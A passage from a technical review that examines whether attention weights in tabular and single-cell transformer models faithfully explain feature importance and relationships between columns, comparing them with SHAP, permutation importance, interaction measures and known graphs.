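| [CLS] | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

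Income has the largest attention weight in the [CLS] row, at 0.5, and job type ties for the smallest, at 0.1. But job type has the largest column sum, at 2.0 compared with 1.0 for income, and also the largest diagonal entry.

Column sums count the weights from every token equally, including the age token's weight on job type. In a network with a [CLS] token, that weight affects the prediction only if a later layer carries information from the age token to [CLS]. Counting every token makes more sense in TabTransformer, where all the tokens go to the final network. It is harder to justify including the diagonal, which holds each token's weight on itself. Each layer adds the output of attention to its input tokens, so a token keeps its own information even if its weight on itself is zero.

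### Two correlation studies with opposite results

Gorishniy and colleagues compared their averaged [CLS] weights with permutation importance on eight tables, using the training rows and repeating each comparison five times. The mean rank correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.92 for attention and from 0.50 to 0.90 for integrated gradients. Attention had the higher correlation on five of the eight tables, by a wide margin on some, such as a table of songs (0.92 against 0.50). They concluded that averaging attention maps can be a good choice for the compute it takes, but warned that similar correlations don't mean that the two methods produce similar rankings.

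A year later, Borisov and colleagues compared attention with KernelSHAP on 750 rows of Adult. They used absolute SHAP values because attention weights can't be negative. The correlations were about what random rankings would give: 0.07 for TabNet's masks, −0.01 and 0.00 for TabTransformer's column sums and diagonal, and −0.04 and 0.01 for SAINT's.

The two comparisons differ in almost every respect:

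| | FT-Transformer comparison | Adult comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | FT-Transformer | TabNet, TabTransformer, SAINT |
| Attention scores | [CLS] weights | Masks, column sums, diagonals |
| Level | Averages over the training rows | Single rows |
| Reference | Permutation importance | KernelSHAP |
| Tables | Eight, all numerical | One, with eight categorical and six numerical columns |
| Rank correlation | 0.77 to 0.92 | −0.04 to 0.07 |

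The margins of error support reading the Adult figures as averages of correlations computed separately for each row. These margins range from 0.007 to 0.010, and averaging 750 correlations between unrelated rankings of 14 columns would give a margin of about 0.010.

### Which differences could explain the gap

Attention weights are much less likely to agree with SHAP values on a single row than on averages over many rows. A SHAP value measures how far a column moves the prediction away from the average, so if our nurse's debt is typical of applicants, its SHAP value may be close to zero. The network still has to process the debt column to produce that result, so the column's attention weight needn't be small. This matters less over thousands of applicants, because many of them have unusual debts. If the model relies on debt, the column gets a high average on both measures.

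TabNet's results on Adult fit this explanation. Its global ranking of columns correlates at 0.64 with a SHAP ranking, while its scores for single rows correlate at 0.07 with KernelSHAP's scores. The comparison is rough because the SHAP ranking that Arık and Pfister used came from a different model.

Still, averaging probably can't explain the whole gap. Suppose each applicant's scores consist of a stable part, common to all applicants, and an individual part, and that the individual parts of attention and SHAP are unrelated. If the stable parts correlate at 0.8 and the scores for single rows at 0.05, the stable part can account for only about 6% of the variation in each row's scores. That would be surprisingly little for a table like Adult, where age comes first and race near the bottom in all four global rankings that Arık and Pfister list.

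A second experiment by Borisov and colleagues gives better evidence because it ranked columns by their mean score over all rows. They ran a deletion test 15 times on Adult, retraining the network after each removal. They also removed columns in the opposite order, where a good ranking should keep accuracy high for as long as possible. When the most important columns went first, TabNet's masks and TabTransformer's diagonal seemed to identify them best. When the least important went first, only TabNet was significantly better than the others. SAINT's scores did not stand out in either order, whether taken from column sums or the diagonal. Since the scores were averaged, SAINT's weak results must have another cause.

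One possible explanation is the way the attention weights are turned into scores. SAINT, like FT-Transformer, predicts from a [CLS] token, so summing each column of the attention matrix includes many weights that may have little to do with the output. SAINT also has attention between applicants, and a map of the table's columns leaves out whatever the network takes from other rows. Scoring the same trained SAINT by its [CLS] row would show how much the scoring method matters, with little extra computation.

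TabTransformer's attention covers only Adult's eight categorical columns, so age and capital gain, which are first and third in the SHAP ranking, have no attention weights. Counting their weights as zero would rank them last, while leaving them out would limit the comparison to less important columns. On the eight numerical tables in the FT-Transformer study, TabTransformer would have had no attention weights to compare.

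The choice of reference probably matters less. Permutation importance and KernelSHAP both replace a column's values with those from other rows, and they should often rank columns similarly when scores are averaged over many rows. KernelSHAP's sampling adds some noise to the scores for single rows.

The choice of tables could matter more. Gorishniy and colleagues measured FT-Transformer's accuracy on Adult but left Adult out of their attention comparison, so the two studies' results can't be compared on the same table. Running FT-Transformer on Adult, with scores for single rows as well as averages, would distinguish between several of these explanations.

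Until someone does this, the high correlations support using averaged [CLS] weights for a quick global ranking of numerical columns, but not telling our nurse that the bank refused her because of the column with the highest weight in her row.

### What retraining measures

Retraining needs no baseline value, because the new network is trained without the removed column. But the network tested at each step is then not the one whose attention weights were used to rank the columns.

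If the original network relied entirely on income, a network retrained without income might switch to a related column such as job type and lose almost no accuracy, so a faithful ranking would look wrong. A ranking can also score well by finding the most informative columns, whether or not the original network used them. The good results for TabNet and the poor ones for SAINT are therefore weaker evidence about the original networks.

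### Rankings that change between training runs

Retraining TabNet with a new random seed may change its ranking of the columns, even on the same data. Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022) tested this in *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* with an artificial table of ten columns. The label depends on column 6 in 45% of the rows, column 1 in 35% and column 2 in the remaining 20%. The other seven columns are noise. The researchers therefore expected the order 6, 1, 2.

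TabNet produced that order in only four of ten runs, although its accuracy was above 99.6% every time. In three other runs, it had the right three columns in the wrong order. Networks with different starting weights may rely on columns 1 and 6 to different degrees, so the masks aren't necessarily at fault.

In the last three runs, a noise column came third, ahead of column 2, and this is a more serious error. A network that ignored column 2 would have to guess on a fifth of the rows, which would limit its accuracy to about 90%. All three networks were more than 99.8% accurate, so they must have used column 2 even though it ranked below noise in their masks.

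Permutation importance, applied to a random forest and to boosted trees, ranked the columns in the expected order. The plain gradient of a neural network swapped columns 1 and 6 in half its runs but always ranked the three relevant columns highest. On other tables too, Uçar and Hajiramezanali found gradient methods more consistent than networks that generate masks.

Uçar and Hajiramezanali's remedy, XTab, trains a small mask-generating network ten times and averages its parameters. The averaged network ranked the three columns correctly in all ten trials. It can have a higher prediction error than the networks it came from, so XTab adds a newly trained mask before making its final predictions. The importance scores come only from the averaged mask, so they describe the table better than they describe the model that makes the predictions. Uçar and Hajiramezanali also acknowledge that scores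 for single rows are biased towards columns that matter across the whole table.

Wa, Lu and Wang (2023), in *Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data*, changed the network instead, enlarging the part of TabNet that computes the masks and replacing sparsemax with entmax, a less strict function. They also proposed a measure of how stable a model's importance scores are. Using a table of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, they report that their version was both more stable by this measure and more accurate. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the scores are correct, because a method that ignored the data and always ranked the columns in the same order would be perfectly stable.

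### Making the masks sparser

TabNet's masks are often less sparse on real tables than sparsemax might suggest. On Adult, Si, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *InterpreTabNet*, found that each mask highlighted several columns for a given person, and that the masks of different steps overlapped. Even when they limited TabNet to two steps, it used every column in at least one of them. (Wa and colleagues also call their network InterpreTabNet, but the two are unrelated.)

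In the version by Si and colleagues, the network draws each mask from a Gumbel-Softmax distribution, a smooth approximation to picking one column at random. Training rewards larger differences between the masks of different steps, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. An algorithm tries a range of values for the strength of this reward, r_M, and selects one that keeps accuracy competitive while meeting targets for readable masks, such as a small number of columns with a large share each.

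The resulting masks have a few bright columns and almost no overlap. Each mask controls what enters its step, so a step with one bright column receives little from the others. But the reward also pushes the network to use different columns at each step. If income were the only column that mattered, later steps would still be rewarded for using others. Si and colleagues discuss this objection and reply that, in practice, their network selects fewer columns than TabNet does.

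InterpreTabNet was more accurate than TabNet on four of seven tables, including Adult (87.4% against 85.6%), and less accurate on the other three. On a table used to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, its accuracy was 96.6%, against 99.9% for TabNet. Arık and Pfister note that smell alone is enough for more than 98.5% accuracy on that table, so the sparser network did worse than a rule that uses a single column.

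Si and colleagues tested faithfulness on artificial tables like those in the TabNet paper. On a table where four columns determined the target, InterpreTabNet's masks highlighted those four more clearly than TabNet's did. InterpreTabNet also predicted better than existing methods on four of the six tables, but accurate predictions don't show that the masks are faithful.

They also asked 20 graduate students which of five figures was best for finding the important columns, and 13 chose InterpreTabNet's. The students had no way to check which columns the networks used, so the survey measured how readable the figures were. In a companion survey, 12 of 20 preferred the explanations that GPT-4, a language model, wrote from InterpreTabNet's masks to those it wrote from TabNet's. A split at least that uneven would occur about half the time if respondents had no preference.

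### One weight per column at the entrance

sTabNet avoids the problem of combining heads, layers or steps. Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues (2024), in *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models*, put a single attention layer in front of the network. It has a learned vector w with one entry per column, and computes the weights as

α = softmax(φ(X, w))

where X holds the input values and φ is a simple scoring function, such as a product of the two. The next layer connects each of its units to only a small group of related columns. The attention weights themselves serve as the importance scores.

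Raieli and colleagues tested these scores on artificial tables of 1,000 rows and 100 columns. Ten columns carried information about six classes, and the other 90 were noise. The attention weights separated the informative columns from the noise, although less clearly when the classes were hard to tell apart. Like Borisov and colleagues, they then removed columns and retrained. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the columns with the highest weights first, while starting with the lowest weights mainly removed noise. This result is more convincing than it would be on a real table, because the informative columns are known in advance.

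They also argue that attention separates signal from noise better than SHAP does. However, the SHAP values in this comparison explain XGBoost, whose accuracy fell almost to chance on the hardest tables. If a model misses the informative columns, a faithful explanation should give those columns low scores. The comparison shows that sTabNet learned these tables better than XGBoost did with its standard settings. Comparing the explanations would require computing SHAP values for sTabNet as well.

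The evidence from real data is thinner. On a breast cancer table, the 100 genes with the highest attention weights included many with known links to cancer. On three other tables, Raieli and colleagues added another attention layer that scored small groups of columns. Removing the five columns in the top-scoring group reduced accuracy more than removing five random columns, but a useful ranking should do much better than random.

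### Heads that do unequal work

The studies discussed so far date from 2021 to 2024, before pretrained transformers became the best performers on ordinary tables. Newer work has only begun to revisit the question. In an easy test on TabPFN, *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found that attention and SHAP identified the same two informative columns among random ones.

A finding from August 2026 bears directly on the FT-Transformer recipe, which gives every head the same weight in the average. JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, measured how much each head matters to a trained network. They used TransTab, a transformer for tables with six layers of eight heads, and scored each head by

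I_h = average over rows of | Att_h(x) · ∂L/∂Att_h(x) |

where Att_h(x) is the head's output for row x and L is the network's error. A head scores high if its output is large and small changes to that output would change the error a lot.

To check the scores, they removed 10, 20, 30 and then 40 of the 48 heads on each of 40 tables, for a total of 160 comparisons. They tried six removal strategies, two of which removed the lowest-scoring heads first. One or the other of these two preserved performance best in 116 of the 160 comparisons, when chance would give about 53. Removing the highest-scoring heads first reduced performance the most.

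The important heads were scattered across the layers, and their positions varied from table to table. A fixed rule, such as using only the last layer, is therefore unlikely to select them for every table. On average, the networks still performed well without their ten least important heads. In an equal average over 48 heads, those ten would supply about a fifth of every column's score while contributing little to the prediction.

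An obvious remedy is to weight each head's [CLS] row by I_h before averaging. JadAllah and colleagues scored heads, not columns, so their experiments don't show whether this weighting would bring the column ranking closer to permutation importance or SHAP.

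## Attention maps as a picture of relationships between variables

A column score uses only part of an attention map. The full map has a weight for every pair of columns, which is why attention seemed well suited to tables. *RobIn* (2022), which describes a network for diagnosing schizophrenia, says that self-attention shows "the importance of every feature j to each feature i". But columns can be related in several ways, and a pair that is related in one way may be unrelated in another. If the income token puts a weight of 0.5 on debt, saying that income and debt are related leaves open which kind of relationship is meant.

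### Four kinds of relationship

Someone looking at a large weight between two columns might take it to mean any of the following:

- Correlation: the two columns tend to rise and fall together, or in opposite directions, across applicants.
- Conditional dependence: a link between them remains once all the other columns are known. Suppose older applicants owe less only because they earn more. Age and debt are then correlated, but among applicants with the same income, age says nothing about debt.
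- Interaction: the effect of one column on the model's output depends on the value of the other. This is a property of the model's function, not of the table.
- Causation: changing one column would change the other.

Two small examples show that columns can interact in their effect on the target without being correlated, and the reverse. In one table, columns *a* and *b* are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the target is *a* × *b*. In the other, *a* and *b* have a correlation of 0.8 and the target is *a* + *b*. Assume a model has learned each target exactly.

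| | Independent columns, target *a* × *b* | Correlated columns, target *a* + *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated? | No | Yes |
| Conditionally dependent, given the other inputs? | No | Yes |
| Interacting in the model? | Yes | No |
| Does one cause the other? | No | The table can't tell us |

To check for an interaction, we can compute f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0). This gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the product and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the sum. Reading a large weight between *a* and *b* as a sign of interaction would therefore be correct for the product table but not the sum table, and reading it as a sign of correlation would be correct only for the sum table.

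Conditional dependence also changes if the target counts as one of the known columns. If *a* and *b* are independent and the target is *a* × *b*, knowing that the target is 0 and *a* = 1 tells us that *b* must be 0, so the two columns become dependent once we know the target. The same happens when the columns only add, since *a* + *b* = 1 and *a* = 1 also imply that *b* = 0.

### Reading maps by their column names

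*AutoInt* (Song, Duan and colleagues, 2018) uses attention to predict whether a person will click on an advertisement or like a film. Its network makes a token for each column and computes attention weights much as FT-Transformer does. The paper's stated aim is to find interactions, which are non-additive combinations of columns, such as products. But it defines the attention weight between two columns as the "correlation" between them.

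Song and colleagues illustrate the weights with a seven-by-seven heat map for MovieLens, a table of film ratings. For one user who liked a film, the map highlights gender, age and genre. They find this reasonable because the user is a man aged 18 to 24, the film is an action thriller, and young men tend to like such films. Averaged over the whole table, the strongest links include gender with genre, age with genre, and the time of the rating with the film's release date. The heat map would look the same whether the last pair interacts, because people lose interest in films as the films get older, or is simply correlated, because nobody can rate a film before its release.

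Song and colleagues also found that accuracy rose sharply when they added one attention layer to a network that had none. This shows that combining columns helps, but it doesn't show that the pairs with the largest weights are the ones that matter.

To compute attention between rows, SAINT joins all of an applicant's tokens into one long vector and applies ordinary attention to the applicants in a batch, as *ProbSAINT* (2024) explains. The resulting map links applicants, not columns. Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* that the network was designed for tables, but *SAINT* (Somepalli, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its attention with handwritten digits and remarks that the map resembles the image. A table has no such image to compare the map with.

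In *T2G-Former*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried to build a better map into the network, one that would link height with weight, and weight with blood pressure, without also linking height directly with blood pressure. Each link has a strength and an on/off switch. The strength depends on the applicant's values and is computed like an attention score, but with an extra learned multiplier for each entry of the vectors. The switch is the same for every row. To set the switches, the network learns vectors for each column and turns a link on if the similarity between two columns' vectors passes a threshold. It also removes each token's link to itself.

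On the California housing table, the first layer's attention map linked median income to household size, and household size to the number of bedrooms. Yan and colleagues consider these links reasonable. The map also linked longitude to house age, number of rooms and population, which they attribute to bias in the dataset. But these links could just as easily be real, because longitude separates the Californian coast from the interior. If plausible links count as evidence for a map and implausible ones are blamed on the data, no result could show that a map is wrong.

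The design helped prediction a little. When Yan and colleagues replaced it with ordinary attention in every layer, the error on the housing table rose from 0.4553 to 0.4584. Like the AutoInt result, this doesn't test whether the links are correct.

### Following paths through several layers

A single heat map also hides how information moves from one layer to the next. Treviño Gavito, Klabjan and Utke (2023), in *Multi-Layer Attention-Based Explainability via Transformers for Tabular Data*, trace paths through all the layers. Their tokens stand for groups of columns that they choose in advance, such as all the distances in a table about forests. The method has four steps:

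1. Train a transformer with several heads, called the teacher.
2. Train a second transformer, the student, to reproduce the teacher's predictions. The student has more layers but only one head, so each layer has one map.
3. Draw a graph with a node for every group at every layer, and use the attention weights as the probabilities of moving from one node to the next.
4. Find the path with the highest probability, and report the group where it starts as the best explanation.

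A path's probability is the product of its weights. For example, a path with weights of 0.6 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.30, so it is less probable than one with weights of 0.4 and 0.9, which has 0.36. Giving each link a length of −log *a*, where *a* is its weight, makes the most probable path the shortest one, so Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm can find it. To get a second group, the method deletes the starting node and searches again.

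Treviño Gavito and colleagues compared the path method with last-layer attention, gradients, SHAP and a version that averages the teacher's heads. They used a table of forest patches with five groups, a table of network attacks with four, and a company's private table with eight. The methods often ranked different groups first, especially on the private table. When they compared each method's top two groups, the path method shared at least one with each of the others in more than 75% of cases on average. This rose above 92% when they used each method's most common result over repeated training runs.

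Much of the agreement in these figures could arise by chance. Two random pairs drawn from four groups share at least one member 83% of the time, and two from five groups do so 70% of the time. The private table, where the chance rate is 46%, is the only one on which agreement could mean much.

The other evidence comes from soil types in the forest table, where one type of forest grows only on soil types 0 to 9 and another never grows on soils numbered below 9. The path method and last-layer attention often ranked soil first among the groups, while gradients and SHAP rarely did. But a model can ignore soil if another variable, such as elevation, carries much of the same information. The comparison may also be unfair to SHAP, because it scores a group by its mean absolute value. If that mean runs over the 40 yes-or-no columns for soil, most of which are zero for any patch, it will be low even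 when soil matters.

The paths have further problems as explanations. The student's training includes a term that rewards spreading attention over more groups, so the weights partly reflect that term. The published formula also appears to run the paths backwards. In the paper's notation, *a*ⱼₖ is the share that group *j* takes from group *k*, so information flows from *k* to *j*, but the formula uses this weight for the step from *j* to *k*. Treviño Gavito and colleagues define an explanation only as a "plausible, but not necessarily faithful" rationale.

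### Testing maps against a known graph

Dubbeldam and colleagues made the most direct test of whether a map shows how columns relate, using artificial tables whose relationships they knew. Each table had ten variables, one of which was the target. They drew a graph that linked two variables if they were conditionally dependent given all the others, including the target. They state that a link doesn't mean causation.

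They generated two types of table, with three tables of each:

- In the Gaussian tables, they drew a random graph in which each pair had a 26.7% chance of a link. They then drew a covariance matrix consistent with the graph and sampled normally distributed rows from it.
- In the nonlinear tables, they arranged the variables in layers and computed each one from its "parents" in the layer above, using formulas such as (x₁x₂ + x₁²)/2, plus noise. They then dropped the arrows' directions and linked any two parents of the same variable, because knowing the child makes its parents dependent. They also linked variables that shared a hidden source.

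The study tested FT-Transformer and three graph networks (FiGNN, INCE and T2G-Former), which pass messages between columns along weighted links. It left out TabPFN, which encodes columns in groups, so its maps have no separate weight for each pair of columns. The reference was BDgraph, a statistical method designed to recover such graphs from data.

For FT-Transformer, Dubbeldam and colleagues set each token's weight on itself to zero, divided each row of the map by its largest remaining weight, and averaged over test rows, heads and layers. They then measured the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen true link has a higher weight than a randomly chosen absent link. The table gives the range of average AUCs across the three tables of each type and training sets of 1,000 to 4,000 rows.

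| Method | Gaussian tables | Nonlinear tables |
|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.45–0.52 | 0.37–0.75 |
| FiGNN | 0.40–0.52 | 0.33–0.62 |
| INCE | 0.47–0.54 | 0.44–0.67 |
| T2G-Former | 0.50–0.56 | 0.47–0.59 |
| BDgraph | 0.95–1.00 | 0.59–0.84 |

Averaged over tables, all four networks scored close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Training on up to 100,000 rows on two of the tables didn't help. The Gaussian results are especially damaging because BDgraph recovers almost the whole graph from the data, although it has an advantage there because it assumes normally distributed data.

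The averages hide large differences between the nonlinear tables. FT-Transformer scored 0.71 to 0.75 on one of them, well above BDgraph's 0.59 to 0.61. On another it scored 0.37 to 0.39, so absent links tended to get more weight than true ones. These scores varied fairly little between training runs, which suggests that the maps aren't random. They seem to contain some other pattern, which happens to match one graph and not the other.

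Dubbeldam and colleagues also trained the networks with every false link blocked. This generally helped most on small training sets, and in a few cases it made predictions slightly worse. On one nonlinear table with 1,000 training rows, FT-Transformer's R², the share of the target's variation that it predicts, rose from 0.685 to 0.701. INCE rose from 0.617 to 0.693 and T2G-Former from 0.606 to 0.695, while FiGNN fell from 0.686 to 0.677. With 4,000 rows, FT-Transformer gained only 0.001.

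Dubbeldam and colleagues conclude that networks should learn the right graph because it improves predictions. However, the blocked links include those between the target and irrelevant columns, so the true graph also shows which columns are relevant. That alone might explain most of the gain. FiGNN, which has no token for the target, generally didn't benefit, and T2G-Former benefited less when they changed it to work without a target token. TabPFN reached an R² of 0.720 on the same 1,000 rows without being given any graph, higher than any of the four networks reached with the true links.

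### What predicting one column requires

Ten variables form 45 pairs, of which nine include the target and 36 are pairs of inputs. Training rewards a network for predicting the target, not for learning how the inputs relate to each other. In the Gaussian tables, the best possible prediction is a weighted sum of the variables linked to the target, with no interactions between inputs. A network can therefore make this prediction without learning anything about the 36 input pairs.

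Dubbeldam and colleagues acknowledge that training rewards only prediction, and regard this as a weakness of current methods. It also limits what their test can show about the networks. A map could describe a network's computation accurately and still score 0.5, because the network could predict well without computing most of the graph. The test therefore measures whether maps reveal the structure of the data more than whether they reveal the workings of the model. The results are strong evidence against reading a map from a prediction network as a diagram of how a table's columns relate, as Song and colleagues and Yan and colleagues do for some of their links.

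Scoring the nine target pairs separately would be a fairer test of the networks. The conversion from map to graph could also be improved, because it can turn negligible weights into strong links. If a token's attention weights are 0.97 on itself and 0.02 and 0.01 on two others, dropping the self-weight and dividing by the largest remaining weight turns 0.02 and 0.01 into 1 and 0.5. Dubbeldam and colleagues say they found no strong evidence that combining the maps another way would change their conclusions.

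A small network shows why the weights between inputs can be irrelevant even when the inputs interact. Suppose the target is

y = a·b + c

where *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1. The network has one attention layer and predicts from [CLS] alone. (We can leave out the normalisation steps.) The attention layer updates all four tokens, but the network then discards the tokens for *a*, *b* and *c*. The weight that *a*'s token puts on *b* affects only *a*'s updated token. We could change it from 0 to 1 and the prediction would stay exactly the same.

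Yet the network can compute the product. Let [CLS] give all four tokens a weight of 0.25, and let the value vectors store *a*, *b* and *c* in separate entries. The [CLS] token then receives (a/4, b/4, c/4). The feed-forward network multiplies these by 4 and computes

ReLU(a + b − 1) + c

The first term is 1 if *a* and *b* are both 1 and 0 otherwise, so it equals a·b. The [CLS] row of the map is completely flat for every applicant, even though *a* interacts with *b* and not with *c*.

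In a deeper network, the weight between *a* and *b* can affect the prediction through a later layer, but only the [CLS] row of the last layer's map can affect it. Averaging the maps over all layers, as Dubbeldam and colleagues did for FT-Transformer, therefore includes last-layer weights that can't affect the prediction.

A large attention weight doesn't establish that columns interact. Suppose a token's weights are the same for every applicant, with 0.9 on debt. In the first layer, the token receives 0.9 times debt's value vector plus fixed multiples of the other columns' value vectors, which is a sum of separate contributions from each column. An attention layer can make columns interact only if its weights vary between applicants, and a heat map averaged over the whole table doesn't show that variation.

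### Measures designed for interactions

Statisticians have measures that look for interactions in a model's output and don't use attention at all. The H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu introduced in 2008, compares the joint effect of two columns with the sum of their separate effects. It starts from partial dependence: set income to 40,000 for every applicant, leave the other columns alone, and average the model's predictions. Repeating this for other incomes gives a curve, PD_j, and varying two columns together gives a surface, PD_jk. After shifting each to have an average of zero, we compute

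H²_jk = Σ (PD_jk − PD_j − PD_k)² / Σ PD_jk²

where the sums run over the rows of the table. H² is 0 if the two columns only add, and 1 if all of their joint effect comes from the interaction.

For y = a·b + c with independent columns, H² is 0 for *a* and *c* because they don't interact. For *a* and *b*, it depends on how the columns are coded. If they take the values −1 and 1, neither has any effect on average, so H² is 1. If they take the values 0 and 1, raising *a* increases the average prediction by half a point. This counts as a separate effect of *a*, so H² is only 1/3. A bank should therefore be careful when comparing H² between pairs of columns.

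Shapley interaction values apply the same idea to a single applicant. For columns *j* and *k*, they average

v(S ∪ {j, k}) − v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S ∪ {k}) + v(S)

over sets S of the other columns. Each set has the weight |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)!, and v and M mean the same as in the formula for ordinary Shapley values.

Ordinary Shapley values gave income and debt 0.5 each, both for the model that refuses applicants only if they have both problems and for the model that refuses them if they have either. The interaction value distinguishes the two models, because it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the first and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the second.

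The choice between marginal and conditional values also affects interactions. In the earlier comparison, two standard normal columns had a correlation of 0.8 and the applicant had a 2 in both. Suppose the model now computes f = *a* + *b*. In the marginal version, knowing either column gives a prediction of 2 and knowing both gives 4, so the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. In the conditional version, knowing *a* = 2 also raises the expected value of *b* to 1.6, so the prediction is 3.6, and the same holds for knowing *b*. The interaction is then 4 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −3.2, even though the model only adds the columns. The marginal version is therefore better for studying the model's function, despite its impossible applicants.

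Both measures need many extra predictions, and a table with 100 columns has 4,950 pairs. In *Attention-like feature explanation for tabular data*, Konstantinov and Utkin (2021) try to reduce this computation by training a second model to explain the first. The second model learns several curves for each column and represents the interaction between two columns by multiplying their curves. It combines the curves with attention-like weights, but Konstantinov and Utkin specify that these weights don't indicate a column's impact.

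Attention maps could also be checked against the H-statistic or Shapley interaction values. A researcher could rank the pairs of columns in a trained FT-Transformer by attention weight and by H², and see whether the rankings agree. Unlike the known-graph experiment, this would test the map against the function the model learned.

### Gene tables with known links

Biologists have better references than most banks for checking attention maps. In a single-cell table, each row is a cell, each column is a gene, and each value is the gene's activity in that cell. Some genes regulate others, and databases such as TRRUST list regulatory links established by experiments. Researchers can also use CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to switch a gene off or increase its activity and see which other genes change. They can then compare the attention between genes with evidence of causation.

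Several large transformers, including scGPT and Geneformer, are trained on millions of cells. Their training involves predicting some genes from others, so they have to learn links between columns. This answers part of the objection to the experiment on artificial tables. To draw a gene network from scGPT, *scPRINT* averages the attention maps over the heads of the last layer and over all the cells, then drops the token that represents the whole cell.

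In *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested whether attention weights recover known regulatory links and whether they predict which genes change when another gene is switched off. The weights did recover known links to some extent. For nine regulator genes with enough known targets, Geneformer's weights distinguished targets from other genes with an average AUC of 0.65 in one late layer and 0.67 in another. All nine genes scored above chance in both layers.

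Some of that signal may come from the genes' individual properties rather than the links between them. In K562 leukaemia cells, the AUC for known links fell from 0.66 to 0.54 after Kendiukhov removed what each gene's average activity, variability and frequency of zero readings could explain. In another analysis, controlling for how similarly two genes behave removed only 3% of the signal.

Attention did worse at predicting the effects of switching genes off. Across 280 such experiments on K562 cells, Geneformer's attention had an AUC of 0.704 and simple correlation had 0.703. Ranking genes by variance, ignoring which gene was switched off, gave 0.881. Genes whose activity varies a lot are more likely to show a detectable change after any intervention. When Kendiukhov combined variance, average activity and frequency of zeros in one model, the AUC was 0.895, and adding attention changed it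 by −0.0004.

Results from a second cell type, retinal cells, show why this control matters. Attention scored 0.748 and correlation 0.658, but that lead is not enough to show that attention finds real regulatory links. The genes' individual properties gave an AUC of 0.942, and adding attention raised it by just 0.0001. Kendiukhov also ran the procedure on artificial data with planted links, where adding information about pairs raised the AUC by 0.45 to 0.52, so the test can detect useful links when they exist.

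Removing heads gave a similar result. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their weights matched known regulatory links. Removing the top 50 did not statistically significantly change the AUC for predicting the effects of switching genes off (0.704 before, 0.701 after), but removing 20 random heads significantly lowered it to 0.697. The heads that best match known regulatory links are apparently not especially important for this task.

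An attention weight's effect depends on the value vector it multiplies, so a score can take both into account. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), a preprint of the same study, tested a simple score of this kind and found that it predicted the effects of switching genes off less well than raw attention did. The score's best layer had an AUC of 0.587, against 0.787 for the best layer of raw attention. This doesn't rule out other ways of using the value vectors.

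*Central Dogma Transformer II* reports more encouraging evidence for the gene GFI1B. It ranks 2,361 genes by the attention weight from GFI1B, and separately by how much each gene changed in an experiment on GFI1B. The top 100 genes in each ranking have 28 in common, compared with about four expected by chance. Ranking the same genes by variance would show how many of the 28 a method could find without information about GFI1B.

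## Whether attention explains a prediction

Suppose the bank's network refuses our nurse a loan, and its [CLS] token puts a weight of 0.6 on debt. It is tempting to conclude that her debt led to the refusal. That conclusion rests on several assumptions:

- The weight on debt determines how much debt contributes.
- The debt token still represents debt.
- Information about debt reaches the prediction only through this weight.
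- Other weights would have led to a different prediction.
- The weight shows whether debt counted for or against her.

Small examples are enough to show that each of these can fail.

### Where the assumptions fail

A head multiplies each feature's weight by its value vector, so the weight alone doesn't determine how much the feature contributes to the head's output. Suppose each value vector is a single number. If age has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, it contributes 0.09. If debt has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5, it contributes 0.5.

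Deleting a token gives yet another answer, because the remaining weights have to grow until they add up to 1 again. Without debt, the output falls from 0.59 to 0.1. Without age, it rises to 5, because age's large weight was keeping debt's weight small. In general, deleting token *i* changes the output by

a_i (F − v_i) / (1 − a_i)

where a_i is its weight, v_i its value and F the original output. A token with a large weight therefore makes no difference if its value equals the weighted average of all the values.

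After the first layer, the debt token also contains information from other columns, so a large attention weight on the debt token in the next layer may partly be a weight on income.

Information can also bypass a particular attention weight. Each layer adds the output of attention to the token's existing vector, so [CLS] can receive information about debt in the first layer and keep it, even if its last-layer weight on debt is zero. The feed-forward network can also remove information that attention passed on. If it computes ReLU(z − 3), where z is debt's contribution, any contribution below 3 disappears, even if the attention weight on debt is large.

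Very different weights can produce the same output. If three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give 2. The first heat map would highlight only the middle column, and the second would highlight only the other two.

Softmax weights are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction. If income and debt both have a weight of 0.4, but their values are −2 and 2, income lowers the risk score by 0.8 and debt raises it by 0.8, but the heat map shows both in the same colour.

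### Alternative weights in trained networks

These examples don't show how often such problems occur in practice. Most of the evidence comes from text, where *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started a long debate. Its main networks were BiLSTMs, an older design that reads a text in both directions, so each word's vector also depends on the words around it. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction.

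Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the output after deleting the word. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite order. On IMDb film reviews, attention and the gradient had an average τ of 0.37, so they ranked about 69% of pairs in the same order. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, τ was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

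The same comparison on a simpler network, which processes each word separately before the attention layer, gave a correlation of about 0.65 between the attention weights and the gradient on both datasets. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the BiLSTM mixing information across words before the attention layer computes the weights.

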